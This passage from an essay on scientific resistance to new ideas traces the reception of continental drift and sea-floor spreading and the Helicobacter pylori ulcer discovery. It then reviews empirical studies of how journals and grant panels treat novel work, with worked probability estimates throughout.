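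Oreskes says flatly that the explanation is false. Geologists had several mechanisms to choose from in the 1920s. Reginald Daly of Harvard proposed that continents slid downhill under gravity over a glassy layer. The Irish physicist John Joly thought radioactive heat periodically melted the layer below the crust, so that even small forces could move the continents for a while. Geologists were also dissatisfied with their older theories. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, quotes Daly's 1921 complaint about the "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building".

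Geologists had accepted other things they could not explain. Nobody knew what caused the ice ages, or what had pushed huge sheets of rock many kilometres across the Alps. Van der Gracht reminded the symposium that geologists had once firmly denied that such sheets were possible. Their possibility, he wrote, "has only been demonstrated by fact, not explained". Du Toit likewise thought geologists could accept drift before they knew its cause.

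For Oreskes, three American commitments decided the matter:

- **Method.** American geologists admired the "method of multiple working hypotheses", in which a scientist weighs several explanations against the observations before favouring one. Wegener stated his theory in his first chapter and then argued for it, which struck them as advocacy.
- **Isostasy.** American surveyors had made very accurate predictions with a version of isostasy in which mountains stand high because their rock is less dense, not because the crust is thicker there. Drift would squeeze the crust and thicken it, which that version did not allow.
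- **Uniformity.** Geologists interpreted the past by analogy with the present, for instance by inferring ancient climates from fossil animals. If the continents had once been arranged differently, such inferences became much less secure.

The second commitment resembles the crystallographers' belief in periodic crystals, since in both cases scientists came to see a useful assumption as a discovery. The first commitment is a less convincing explanation for the rejection of drift, because the same geologists soon accepted land bridges without independent evidence. They applied their standards of method more strictly to Wegener than to Schuchert and Willis.

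Oreskes is right that geologists did not generally insist on knowing a cause, but the comparison with the Alps is imperfect. Geologists could see old rocks lying on top of young ones in the mountains, so they could tell that the rocks had moved even if they didn't know why. Nobody had seen continents move, and established physics seemed to rule it out, which is worse for a theory than having no known cause. Someone who had read Jeffreys had good reason to give drift a low prior and call it unproven, but much less reason to call it impossible, especially if they believed in sunken continents, which conflicted with physics at least as badly.

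### Holmes's convection currents

Holmes offered a mechanism that met both of Jeffreys's objections. He argued that radioactive elements heat the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust, and make it circulate very slowly. Where a current rises under a continent and divides, it pulls the continent apart, and new ocean floor forms in the gap. Where two currents meet and sink, they squeeze the crust and build mountains. Rock in the lower crust there turns into a denser form and sinks, which makes room for the advancing continent. Because the currents carry the continents, the mechanism doesn't require the tides to push them.

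Earthquake waves seemed to show that the mantle was solid. Holmes answered, as Wegener had, that a material can be rigid under a quick shock and still flow over millions of years. He estimated a speed of about 5 centimetres a year, which would have opened the Atlantic in at least 100 million years. Both figures are close to modern ones.

O'Hara suggests that the proposal won little support because it was only partly quantitative. Holmes wrote that his treatment was "almost entirely qualitative" and needed revision by people who could do the physics. Jeffreys complained that models of this kind did not specify how the mantle rock deforms, so nobody could evaluate them. He also argued that steady currents would build mountains all the time, whereas geologists believed that mountains had formed in separate episodes. Wegener mentioned convection in his last edition but admitted that "the Newton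 of drift theory has not yet appeared", as NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* reports.

Holmes's convection hypothesis gave drift a possible cause but provided no new evidence that it had happened. If geologists had objected only because drift had no possible cause, the hypothesis should have changed many more minds than it did. In North America, the debate largely lapsed after the 1930s.

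### Magnetism in old rocks

In the 1950s British physicists found evidence of a kind that neither side had used before. When lava cools, its iron minerals become magnetised in the direction of the Earth's field. That field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles, so the angle at which a rock's magnetism dips (I) gives the latitude (λ) at which the rock formed:

tan λ = ½ tan I

A lava flow whose magnetism dips at 49 degrees formed about 30 degrees from the equator. Measurements on lavas in India suggested that the country had moved 4,000 to 5,000 kilometres north.

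Rocks of different ages from one continent trace a path for the magnetic pole, but either the pole or the continent could have moved to produce it. Comparing rocks from two continents helps settle the question, because both should give the same path if the continents stayed in place. In 1956 Keith Runcorn showed that the paths for Europe and North America differed, roughly as they should if the Atlantic had opened between them.

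Many geologists distrusted these results, with some reason. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had found that banging some of his samples on a table could turn their magnetism by as much as 90 degrees. In his memoir *The Zebra Pattern*, Morley describes how the American geophysicist John Graham showed him how to remove this unstable magnetism and keep the original. Even so, the paths for older rocks remained confused. Two leading American specialists thought that a rapidly changing magnetic field might explain the data better than drift did.

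### Morley's rejected letter

Between 1960 and 1962 the American geologists Harry Hess and Robert Dietz revived Holmes's idea in a new form, called sea-floor spreading. They proposed that molten rock rises along ridges in the middle of the oceans, hardens and moves away on both sides. Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff had towed a magnetometer over the north-eastern Pacific and found long parallel stripes where the Earth's magnetic field was alternately a little stronger and a little weaker. They published their map in 1961 and admitted that they could not explain the pattern.

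Morley read Dietz's paper in December 1962 and saw how the stripes could have formed. Rock that hardens at a ridge is magnetised in the direction of the Earth's field at the time. New rock then pushes it aside, and if the field has reversed in the meantime, the new strip has the opposite magnetism. Some researchers believed that the field had reversed many times. Morley estimated that it did so about every half a million years. A pair of stripes was about 35 kilometres wide, so the floor must have moved 35 kilometres in a million years, or 3.5 centimetres a year.

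Morley sent his explanation to *Nature* in February 1963 as a short letter. Two months later the journal replied that it had no room. In April he tried the *Journal of Geophysical Research*, which rejected the letter in late August after a referee returned from fieldwork. The referee found the idea interesting, but "most appropriate over martinis". (Morley remembered the phrase as a remark about a cocktail party in *Early Work Leading to the Explanation of the Banded Geomagnetic Imprinting* (1986).) On 7 September *Nature* published a paper by Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge with essentially the same explanation. Morley gave up on publishing his letter because he might have seemed to be copying them.

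Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Seafloor Spreading (1963)* states that both journals found the idea too speculative. By Morley's account, only the second said anything like this, and its referee treated the idea as unproven, not false. Morley blamed a "not invented here" attitude among experts. But he had no measurements of his own and relied on a published map, whereas Matthews had surveyed a ridge in the Indian Ocean. Vine later told Morley that he and Matthews didn't convince many people at first either.

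The referee was right that the letter was speculative, because it assumed both sea-floor spreading and reversals of the magnetic field. Suppose he gave each a 20 per cent chance of being true, independently of the other, so that the chance of both was 4 per cent. If both were true, stripes were almost certain to form. If such regular stripes would otherwise have appeared only 5 per cent of the time, seeing them should have raised the chance that both were true to about 45 per cent. Morley had also proposed testing the idea by dating rocks at widely spaced points on the sea floor and counting the reversals between them. A testable idea with roughly those odds was surely worth publishing.

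The rejection deprived Morley of much of the credit but hardly delayed the science, because the same idea was in print within about two weeks. In that respect the case supports Lederberg's view that a journal's arbitrary refusal does little harm if the work can appear elsewhere, although here the idea appeared only because two other people had also thought of it.

### The profiles of 1966

The new hypothesis led to more precise predictions. The stripes on one side of a ridge should mirror those on the other, and their widths should match the dates of magnetic reversals that other researchers were working out from lavas on land. The first comparisons did not settle the matter. They seemed to require that the sea floor had spread at an uneven rate, and several critics argued that the hypothesis did not fully explain the stripes.

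The evidence that persuaded most doubters came in 1966. A survey of the ridge south of Iceland showed the expected symmetry. The clearest profile, Eltanin-19, recorded in the South Pacific by the research ship Eltanin, showed a long series of stripes that matched on both sides of the ridge. Malinverno, in an account of the geophysicist Walter Pitman's work, calls it the "smoking gun" that the hypothesis had needed. Deep-sea sediment cores recorded the same sequence of reversals. An artefact in one of these methods would not be expected to reproduce the sequence found by the others.

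In 1967 and 1968 Dan McKenzie, Robert Parker and Jason Morgan showed that the Earth's surface moves as a set of rigid plates, and by the early 1970s plate tectonics was the central theory of geology. The theory described how the plates move but did not settle what moves them. In 2011 Krill still described the currents in the mantle as complex and poorly defined. Du Toit had therefore been right that geologists could accept drift before they agreed on its cause. But they did need an answer to the objection that continents cannot plough through solid rock, which sea-floor spreading provided.

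Jeffreys never accepted continental drift. He was 33 when he first called it impossible in print, and his opinion barely changed over the next 50 years despite a great deal of new evidence. He doubted the evidence from rock magnetism, and in the last edition of his textbook, in 1976, he rejected both sea-floor spreading and the sinking of old sea floor into the mantle. The Linda Hall Library profile attributes his resistance to the way brilliant people resist novelty as they grow old, but his early rejection of drift counts against that explanation.

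## Helicobacter pylori: a question the field believed closed

Unlike the geologists who debated continental drift, ulcer specialists around 1980 had a cause they understood (stomach acid) and drugs that healed ulcers by reducing it. When Robin Warren and Barry Marshall proposed that a bacterium caused most ulcers, few specialists thought the cause was still an open question.

### Acid and the drugs that reduced it

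A peptic ulcer is a sore in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the part of the intestine just below it. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) reports that around 1980 most gastroenterologists believed that excess acid, perhaps due to a patient's genes or stress, caused ulcers, and that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive there for long.

The acid theory had a long record. "No acid, no ulcer" had been a medical saying since 1910. The American surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid could produce ulcers by itself, and in the 1940s he began treating patients by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Cimetidine, the first of a new class of acid-suppressing drugs, became available in the 1970s. Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, a post by the physician Kimball Atwood, gives healing rates of over 90 per cent with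 treatment to reduce acid and about 30 per cent with a placebo. Ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the treatment and healed when they resumed it.

These results showed that acid helps to keep an ulcer open, but not that acid is the only cause. If bacteria damage the lining and acid then eats into the damaged spot, removing the acid will heal the ulcer too. The drugs' success and the relapses were both about equally likely under either theory, since a patient who naturally made too much acid would relapse as surely as one who still carried the bacteria. To tell the theories apart, someone had to kill the bacteria, stop all treatment and see whether the ulcers returned.

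### Palmer's 1,180 subjects

Researchers had looked for an ulcer germ before. In the early twentieth century, one blamed a common gut bacterium, and another, Edward Rosenow, blamed streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) reports that others could not reproduce either result. In 1940 two Americans, Freedberg and Barron, reported spiral bacteria in about 40 per cent of the surgical stomach specimens they examined. *Helicobacter pylori* (2001), a handbook edited by Mobley, Mendz and Hazell, recounts that some doctors in Freedberg and Barron's audience had seen ulcers clear up in patients they were treating for syphilis with metals such as bismuth.

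In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, published the results of a much larger search. He took samples of stomach lining from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and found no spiral bacteria. After that, it was natural to suppose that any bacteria seen in a stomach specimen were contamination or had arrived after the disease.

Palmer was wrong. More than half the population probably carried the bacteria at the time, so he should have found them in several hundred people. The usual explanation is that he used haematoxylin and eosin, a stain that shows spiral bacteria poorly. He had cited a paper in which Freedberg and Barron stressed the need for a silver stain. The *Helicobacter pylori* handbook is less definite about the reason and suggests that his team may have seen the bacteria and discounted them.

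The study looked conclusive because it included 1,180 people, but a large sample does not help if the stain cannot show the bacteria. Palmer needed a control, such as a few specimens already known to contain the bacteria, stained and examined in the same way.

Other researchers kept seeing the bacteria. Susumu Ito of Harvard published an excellent photograph of one in 1967. In the mid-1970s two British researchers, Steer and Colin-Jones, found spiral bacteria in 80 per cent of their specimens from stomach ulcers, but when they tried to grow the bacteria, they got only a different organism.

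### The Perth biopsies

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital, saw spiral bacteria coating the stomach lining of a patient with severe gastritis, an inflammation of that lining. Over the next two years he found them in many more specimens, usually along with gastritis. A silver stain made them much easier to see. He also had better samples than Palmer, whose suction instrument took tissue blindly, because by the late 1970s doctors could look into the stomach through a flexible endoscope and choose where to take a sample.

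Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, joined Warren in 1981. They arranged for a man with painful gastritis to take the antibiotic tetracycline, and after 14 days the pain and the gastritis were gone. Since one recovery proved little, in 1982 they began a study of 100 consecutive endoscopy patients. They took two samples from each, one for Warren to examine under a microscope and one for the laboratory to culture.

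Cultures from the first 34 patients grew nothing. Laboratory staff discarded the plates after 48 hours, as they did with throat specimens, because other microbes would have overrun those by then. The 35th patient's plates stayed in the incubator over the long Easter weekend, and small transparent colonies had appeared after about five days. Bacteriologists later named the organism *Helicobacter pylori*.

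More than 65 per cent of the patients carried the bacterium, and almost all of those had gastritis. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers carried it, as did 18 of the 22 with stomach ulcers. If duodenal ulcers had nothing to do with the infection, and 65 per cent of patients carried it, the chance that all 13 would do so was

0.65¹³ ≈ 0.004, or 0.4 per cent

The link was therefore probably real, but it did not show whether the bacteria or the damage came first. The bacteria might have settled in tissue that was already damaged, a possibility Marshall himself raised in print.

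In January 1983 Marshall submitted a report to the Australian Gastroenterology Society's meeting, arguing that the bacteria might cause ulcers. The society accepted 59 of the 67 submissions but not his. Later that year *The Lancet* published separate letters from Marshall and Warren on the bacteria and gastritis, and in 1984 it published their full study. They wrote that it could not prove cause and effect, but that they believed the bacteria were related to gastritis and "probably, to peptic ulceration also".

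Bacteriologists soon accepted that a new species lived in the stomach, because they could stain it and grow it themselves. A British group cultured it in September 1983, and researchers in several countries confirmed the Perth findings within a year or so. They also learned that it survives by burrowing under the stomach's mucus and making ammonia, which neutralises acid. But many gastroenterologists found the claim about ulcers much harder to accept, since it contradicted their explanation of the disease and seemed inconsistent with the success of their treatment.

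### What the self-infection showed

The traditional test of whether a germ causes a disease, named after the bacteriologist Robert Koch, has three requirements. The germ must be present in the diseased tissue, researchers must grow it in pure culture, and the culture must produce the disease in a healthy host. Marshall and Warren had met the first two, but attempts to infect pigs had failed.

In July 1984 Marshall drank the bacteria himself. According to the Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling*, a technician scraped two culture dishes into a beaker of beef broth for him. An endoscopy beforehand had shown a healthy stomach. After a week he was vomiting and had foul breath, and a biopsy found gastritis and the bacteria. Santos-Dutra, da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Helicobacter pylori*, quote his explanation that he was the only person who could give informed consent to the risk.

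The experiment had one subject and no control, but it was good evidence that the bacterium causes gastritis, because severe gastritis was unlikely to start by coincidence in the same week. It did not show that the bacterium causes ulcers. Marshall never had one, and his gastritis cleared up by itself. Popular accounts often say wrongly that he gave himself an ulcer. *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD* (Kao, 2000), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, states that he documented the formation of his own stomach ulcers. *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* (Weintraub, 2010), a magazine article, makes the same mistake in its headline.

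A longer infection would probably not have given him an ulcer either. In the 1970s, more than half the volunteers in an American study of stomach acid developed gastritis, and their acid output fell for months. In hindsight, contaminated equipment had probably infected them. When researchers examined them again more than 15 years later, they still carried the bacterium, but few had developed ulcers.

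### The treatment trials

Marshall, Warren and the microbiologist Stewart Goodwin ran a trial in Perth in 1985 and 1986 with 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. They randomly assigned patients to eight weeks of cimetidine or bismuth, a metal compound that kills the bacterium, and to either the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo. At ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92 per cent of patients with no detectable bacteria and in 61 per cent of the rest. Over the next 12 months, ulcers returned in 21 per cent of the patients who had cleared the infection and 84 per cent of those who were still infected. Seven years later, 3 per cent of patients without the bacterium had an active ulcer, compared with 20 per cent of those with it.

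The acid theory did not predict the relapse figures, since a few weeks of antibiotics should not affect how much acid a patient makes a year later. But one weakness of the trial was that these figures compared patients by whether the infection had gone, rather than by the drugs they had been randomly assigned. The patients who lost the infection might, for instance, have been the ones who took all their tablets.

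Between 1988 and 1990, David Graham's group in Houston compared ranitidine, an acid-suppressing drug, with ranitidine plus bismuth and two antibiotics. All 47 patients whose ulcers healed on ranitidine alone were still infected at the end of treatment, and 95 per cent of them had another ulcer within two years. Patients who remained infected were much more likely to relapse than those whose infection had cleared.

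In 1991 Walter Peterson objected that the bismuth might be healing ulcers by protecting the stomach lining, not by killing bacteria. He also noted that bismuth darkens stools, so patients could tell which treatment they were getting. An Austrian trial published in 1993 addressed these objections by leaving bismuth out. It compared ranitidine alone with ranitidine plus two antibiotics, amoxicillin and metronidazole. Thagard gives the recurrence rates as 85 per cent without the antibiotics and 2 per cent with them. The trial also compared patients by treatment, so the result did not depend on which of them happened to lose the infection.

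In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health convened a panel to weigh the evidence. Its statement, *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994), recommended antibiotics for every ulcer patient who carried the bacterium, whether the ulcer was their first or a recurrence. Clearing the infection cut the one-year risk of another ulcer to under 10 per cent.

The panel was more careful about the cause. It called the link with gastritis well established, but said causation was harder to establish for ulcers, because there was no animal model and most infected people never develop an ulcer. Researchers later produced ulcers by infecting Mongolian gerbils. The panel concluded that the infection appeared to play "an important contributory role". It could recommend the treatment without settling the theory, just as Semmelweis's opponent Carl Braun could enforce handwashing.

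### Was Marshall persecuted?

In the popular story, a closed-minded profession delayed a cure for a decade. Weintraub writes that the medical elite were wrong about ulcers and "didn't want to hear otherwise".

Some experts were scornful. Martin Blaser, an infectious disease specialist, heard Marshall speak in 1983 and thought he was a madman. David Forman, a British cancer researcher, called the idea that bacteria cause stomach diseases, including cancer, "totally crazy". Both rejected a correct claim, but Forman thought it was worth disproving, investigated it, and concluded that the infection was a major factor in both stomach cancer and ulcers. Blaser became one of the leading researchers on the bacterium. The field did not ignore the work either. *Towards an explanatory and computational theory of scientific discovery* (2009) maps which papers on ulcers researchers cited together, and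 the 1984 *Lancet* paper lies in a dense cluster of heavily cited work.

Atwood rejects the idea that dogma or jealousy held medicine back. He points out that doctors in the same period accepted newly discovered infections as the causes of Legionnaires' disease, Lyme disease, toxic shock syndrome and AIDS. He argues that a discovery has to wait for the methods needed to make and test it. By that standard, the ten years from the *Lancet* paper to the consensus statement were about as long as the work required.

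The dates support this fairly well. Each trial had to measure relapse, which meant following patients for at least a year after treatment. The Perth results appeared in 1988, the Houston results in 1992, and the trial that answered Peterson's objection in 1993. Researchers also had to find drugs that worked. In one large early study, only about a quarter of the treated patients lost the infection, so the treatment was a poor test of whether the infection caused ulcers.

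Doctors could not sensibly have started prescribing antibiotics in 1984, in the way that Viennese doctors could have started washing their hands. They did not know which antibiotics to use, all of them had side effects, and acid drugs were safe and relieved symptoms. Treating patients therefore required fairly strong evidence, although running a trial required little. A ten-year delay seems reasonable for this claim, whatever the usual delay in other fields.

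The story of persecution fits John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, much better. In 1958 he decided that an infection caused ulcers and began treating patients with a pill containing three antibiotics. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966, the Greek authorities refused to approve the pill, and in 1968 a medical disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas. He died in 1980, shortly before Marshall and Warren began working together.

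The authorities had good reasons not to approve the pill. Lykoudis had never seen the bacteria he blamed, could not say which species they were, and relied mostly on his patients' testimony. Atwood notes that promoters of worthless cures often present the same kind of evidence. But in 1967 Lykoudis proposed that the country's professors treat 100 patients in a state hospital, half with his pill and half with standard treatment. He wrote that he could understand their refusal to approve the pill but not their refusal to test it. His biographers sympathise with him, so their account may be one-sided, but he was right to object to the refusal to test. Ulcers were common and the proposed trial was small, so even a few per cent chance that the pill worked would have justified running it.

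### Zollman's model of scientists who share too much

Philosophers have used the ulcer case to argue that scientists can communicate too well. Kevin Zollman wrote in 2010 that Palmer's study was "too influential", because so many researchers read it and abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. He illustrated the danger with a model, which *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) describes in detail.

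Each doctor in the model chooses between an old drug, which everyone knows works in 50 per cent of patients, and a new one, which works either somewhat more often or somewhat less often. She starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better, and uses the new drug if that belief is above 50 per cent. In each round she treats some patients, sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is linked to, and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. Doctors learn only from patients on the new drug, so if they all go back to the old one, nobody will ever discover that the new one was better.

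Suppose the new drug really works in 60 per cent of patients, but the doctors know only that the figure is either 60 or 40. Each doctor treats ten patients a round. If k of the ten recover on the new drug, the likelihood ratio in favour of 60 per cent is

1.5^(2k − 10)

Six recoveries multiply a doctor's odds by 2.25, five leave them unchanged, and three cut them to about a fifth.

Four doctors, North, East, South and West, sit in a ring, each linked only to the two beside them. North and South initially favour the new drug. In the first round North is unlucky and only three of North's patients recover, while five of South's do. If all four doctors see all the results, each one's confidence in the new drug drops below 50 per cent and they permanently abandon it, even though it is the better drug.

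In the ring, South never sees North's results and keeps using the new drug. Suppose that from then on six patients in ten recover whenever a doctor uses it. After three more rounds, South's results have persuaded East and West to try the drug, and one round later their results persuade North to start using it again.

| Belief that the new drug is better | North | East and West | South |
|---|---|---|---|
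| At the start | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| After round 1, if everyone shares | 23% | 12% | 32% |
| After round 1, in the ring | 23% | 12% | 70% |
| After round 4, in the ring | 23% | 60% | 96% |
| After round 5, in the ring | 60% | 88% | over 99% |

This run was chosen to illustrate the mechanism, so it doesn't show how often the mechanism operates. When Zollman simulated many runs, fully connected groups agreed sooner than sparsely connected ones but settled on the worse option more often.

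Rosenstock and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the settings. In Zollman's simulations, the better option succeeded 50.1 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, which made them extremely hard to tell apart. With six agents and 1,000 trials per agent in each round, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group shrank to about 2 percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and was effectively zero from 53 per cent. The effect was larger when agents gathered less data per round and mattered only in fairly small groups. Sparse networks always learned more slowly, but their final results were never noticeably worse.

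The difference between ulcer treatments was far larger than this. In the Perth trial, 79 per cent of the patients who lost the infection stayed free of ulcers for a year, compared with 16 per cent of those who kept it. Even a treatment that cleared only a quarter of infections would have raised the ulcer-free share from 16 per cent to about 32 per cent. Any reasonably large trial would have shown that increase, however freely doctors shared the results.

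Palmer's mistake was also of a different kind from North's bad luck, because more subjects would not have corrected it.

### Had researchers already given up on bacteria?

Radomski and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer published. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers, published between 1943 and 1953. Four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, three of them only in a list, while 145 contained the letters "acid".

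A wider search of the medical database PubMed gave a similar result. Of the 2,579 papers on peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, 10 contained a word beginning with "bacter", compared with 13 of 3,251 from 1954 to 1964. Both shares are about 0.4 per cent, so there is no sign that Palmer's study changed what people worked on. These searches cover only English-language papers, most of the core sample is American, and a paper could discuss infection without using the search terms. But if Palmer's study had ended an active programme of bacterial research, the searches should have found more trace of it.

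Researchers in the 1940s also did not see themselves as choosing between acid and bacteria. Many thought that ulcers had several causes, including personality, and the sharp rise in ulcers among soldiers during the Second World War drew attention to stress. Radomski and colleagues add that a widely read study should also attract more critics, who in this case could have noticed the unsuitable stain. They doubt that historians will easily find another case that fits Zollman's model.

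The idea that a field should keep several hypotheses under consideration for a while has held up better than the advice to communicate less. Rosenstock and colleagues accept it because it holds across many versions of the model. But Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that whatever keeps rival theories under consideration can also delay agreement on the right one.

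In the ulcer case, researchers probably shared too little information. The *Helicobacter pylori* handbook describes several groups that each had part of the answer. Anatomists photographed the bacteria. In the late 1950s, Charles Lieber and a colleague found that tetracycline sharply reduced the conversion of urea to ammonia in the stomach, evidence that living bacteria were responsible. Doctors had long known that bismuth helped some patients with stomach trouble. But the clinicians who treated ulcers were mostly unaware of the papers on spiral bacteria, and Lieber's work was largely forgotten.

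## How often reviewers turn away novel work

In 1983 the Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected Barry Marshall's report along with seven others that are now obscure. Researchers have since studied the decisions on thousands of manuscripts and grant proposals, most of them equally obscure. Journals seem to treat novel work fairly well, and funders less well. But none of these researchers checked whether the claims were correct, so nobody has yet measured how often reviewers reject correct claims.

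### Nobel laureates and highly cited authors

For *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, Campanario (2009) searched the autobiographies, interviews and Nobel lectures of science laureates. He found 19 who described colleagues resisting the work that later won them the prize, and 24 who described trouble with editors or referees. *Nature* declined Hans Krebs's report on the citric acid cycle, the reactions by which cells get energy from food, and at first declined Paul Lauterbur's paper on magnetic resonance imaging. *Nature* and *Science* both turned down an early report by Kary Mullis on the polymerase chain reaction, now the standard way to copy DNA.

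Few of these referees seem to have said that the claim was wrong, though one insisted that the helium in which three physicists had discovered superfluidity "cannot do what the authors are suggesting it does". More often the objection was that the paper was uninteresting, unoriginal or a poor fit for the journal. *Nature* told Krebs that it already had enough letters for seven or eight weeks. A biochemistry journal found Arne Tiselius's method for separating proteins too "physical". Referees refused a paper by Baruch Blumberg on the cause of viral hepatitis because researchers had already proposed many candidate viruses, which is a fair reason to doubt a new one. Campanario accepts that some refusals were justified. A referee caught mistakes in Robert Laughlin's first theory of the effect that later won him a Nobel Prize.

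More than 500 people had won a science Nobel by 2009, so the 24 who had trouble with journals make up less than 5 per cent of them. That figure means little, because many laureates never wrote about their dealings with editors. The list also leaves out everyone whose revolutionary paper was rejected by a journal and turned out to be wrong. Campanario warns that his results do not generalise to all laureates.

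He and a colleague, Acedo, also surveyed 815 scientists who had written highly cited articles. Of the 132 who replied, 47 reported no problems with referees, editors or other scientists, which leaves 85, or 64 per cent, who had some. But 683 people did not reply, so the true share could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if none of them had met resistance, to 94 per cent, if all of them had. PLOS, an open-access publisher, quoted the results to support its policy of not judging how large an advance a paper makes.

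Even if everyone had replied, the survey could not show how often reviewers reject correct work, because it covered only successful authors. Leading journals reject most submissions, so authors of ordinary papers might well report just as much trouble getting published.

### What three medical journals turned down

In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014) describes a study in which Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. They compared the later citations of the manuscripts these journals accepted with those of the ones they rejected. The journals published 62, another 757 appeared elsewhere, and the remaining 189 disappeared or changed beyond recognition.

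Manuscripts that referees liked more later received more citations, so the referees had some ability to judge. But the journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to a referee. Several news reports took this as evidence that peer review misses outstanding work.

A blog post, Statsguy's *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?*, points out that the journals accepted only 6.2 per cent of manuscripts, so they would have rejected all 14 about 40 per cent of the time by chance alone. The figure should be slightly lower, because only the 819 manuscripts that reached print could collect citations. The journals accepted 7.6 per cent of those, so the chance is

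(1 − 0.076)¹⁴ ≈ 0.33

The result is therefore no evidence that the journals disfavoured the best papers, though it does suggest that they were not good at finding them. If each of the 14 had been three times as likely as an average manuscript to be accepted, there would have been only about a 3 per cent chance of all 14 being rejected. Siler's team picked out the top 14 after seeing the data, which makes the run of rejections look more striking than it is. The editor of the *British Medical Journal* added that rejecting an excellent laboratory study need not be a mistake if the journal's readers are clinicians.

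On average, rejected papers turn out to be less influential. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that, for 93 per cent of journals, the papers they had rejected later received fewer citations than the median paper in whichever journal published them, with an average of about 40 per cent as many. This is compatible with Boudreau (2026), whose review of 52 experiments on working peer review systems, *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, concluded that reviewers are better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work.

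### Novel papers after publication

Siler's team counted citations but did not measure how novel the manuscripts were. Most researchers who score novelty across thousands of papers count unusual combinations of existing knowledge. In *Bias against novelty in science* (2016), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan scored 1,056,936 articles from 2001 by the journals each one cited. An article scored higher for each pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and higher still if the two journals had little in common. Only 11 per cent of the articles contained any new pair, and the team called the top 1 per cent in each field highly novel.

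Over 14 years, a highly novel paper had 40 per cent higher odds than a comparable paper of being among the most cited 1 per cent in its field, or a chance of roughly 1.4 per cent instead of 1. In the first three years, it was less likely than a comparable paper to be in that group. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show any advantage. The extra citations came mainly from other fields, so the specialists most likely to referee a novel paper were not the ones who later valued it most.

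Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with an impact factor (roughly, the average number of citations per article) 18 per cent below that of comparable papers. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that leading journals resist novelty, which may be true, but their data include no rejected manuscripts. An author who combines two fields may choose a smaller journal because the paper is not an obvious fit for either field's leading journal. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) reports that journals took longer to handle the more novel papers in a sample of some 700,000 publications. The delay could come from hostile referees or from referees who needed more time to understand the paper.

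### Scores for grant proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals for research on hormonal disease. Each of 142 accomplished medical researchers scored 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them. A librarian tagged every proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau's team measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that no paper in PubMed had combined.

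The team estimated that scores fell by 2.7 points from the least novel proposal to the most novel, about one standard deviation of all the scores. Nearly all of the drop occurred among the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

Nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random, so the study's random assignment does not isolate the effect of novelty on the scores. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for each proposal's topic and length and its author's record, but they had that information for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. At about 14 scores per proposal, those 689 scores cover roughly 50 proposals, with perhaps ten in the most novel fifth. The team also could not rule out that the most novel proposals were less promising.

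Random assignment did establish that evaluators scored proposals close to their own research about a point lower than distant ones, probably because they could see more of the faults. This effect was the same size for novel proposals, so a very novel proposal that goes to the nearest specialist is likely to be marked down for both its novelty and its closeness. *Choose Your Moments*, a study of how biomedical researchers weigh reviewers' scores, argues that funders put novel ideas at a disadvantage by averaging those scores, because such ideas seldom get consistently high ones. In the medical school's competition, however, scores for novel proposals were lower but no more scattered than those for other proposals, so combining them differently would not have helped much.

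*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) is the largest study of funding. It covers renewals of more than 100,000 R01 grants, the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), between 1980 and 2015. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured risk in four ways, including how far a project departed from the investigator's earlier work and how much it stood out from its field. On all four measures, the NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, and the gap was larger for new investigators.

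Some of this penalty may be fair, since risky projects fail more often and a panel can reasonably decline to renew a failed project. The data also cover only projects that had already won funding once. Azoulay notes in a research proposal for Brookings (2023) that testing for the same penalty in first applications would require records of the applications that the NIH turned down.

### Manuscripts at 49 journals

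The best evidence on journals points the other way. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, obtained confidential review files for *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals, and analysed 27,323 manuscripts, including many that the journals had rejected. For each pair of journals in a manuscript's references, they compared how often papers cited the two together with how often this would happen if someone shuffled all citations at random:

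z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

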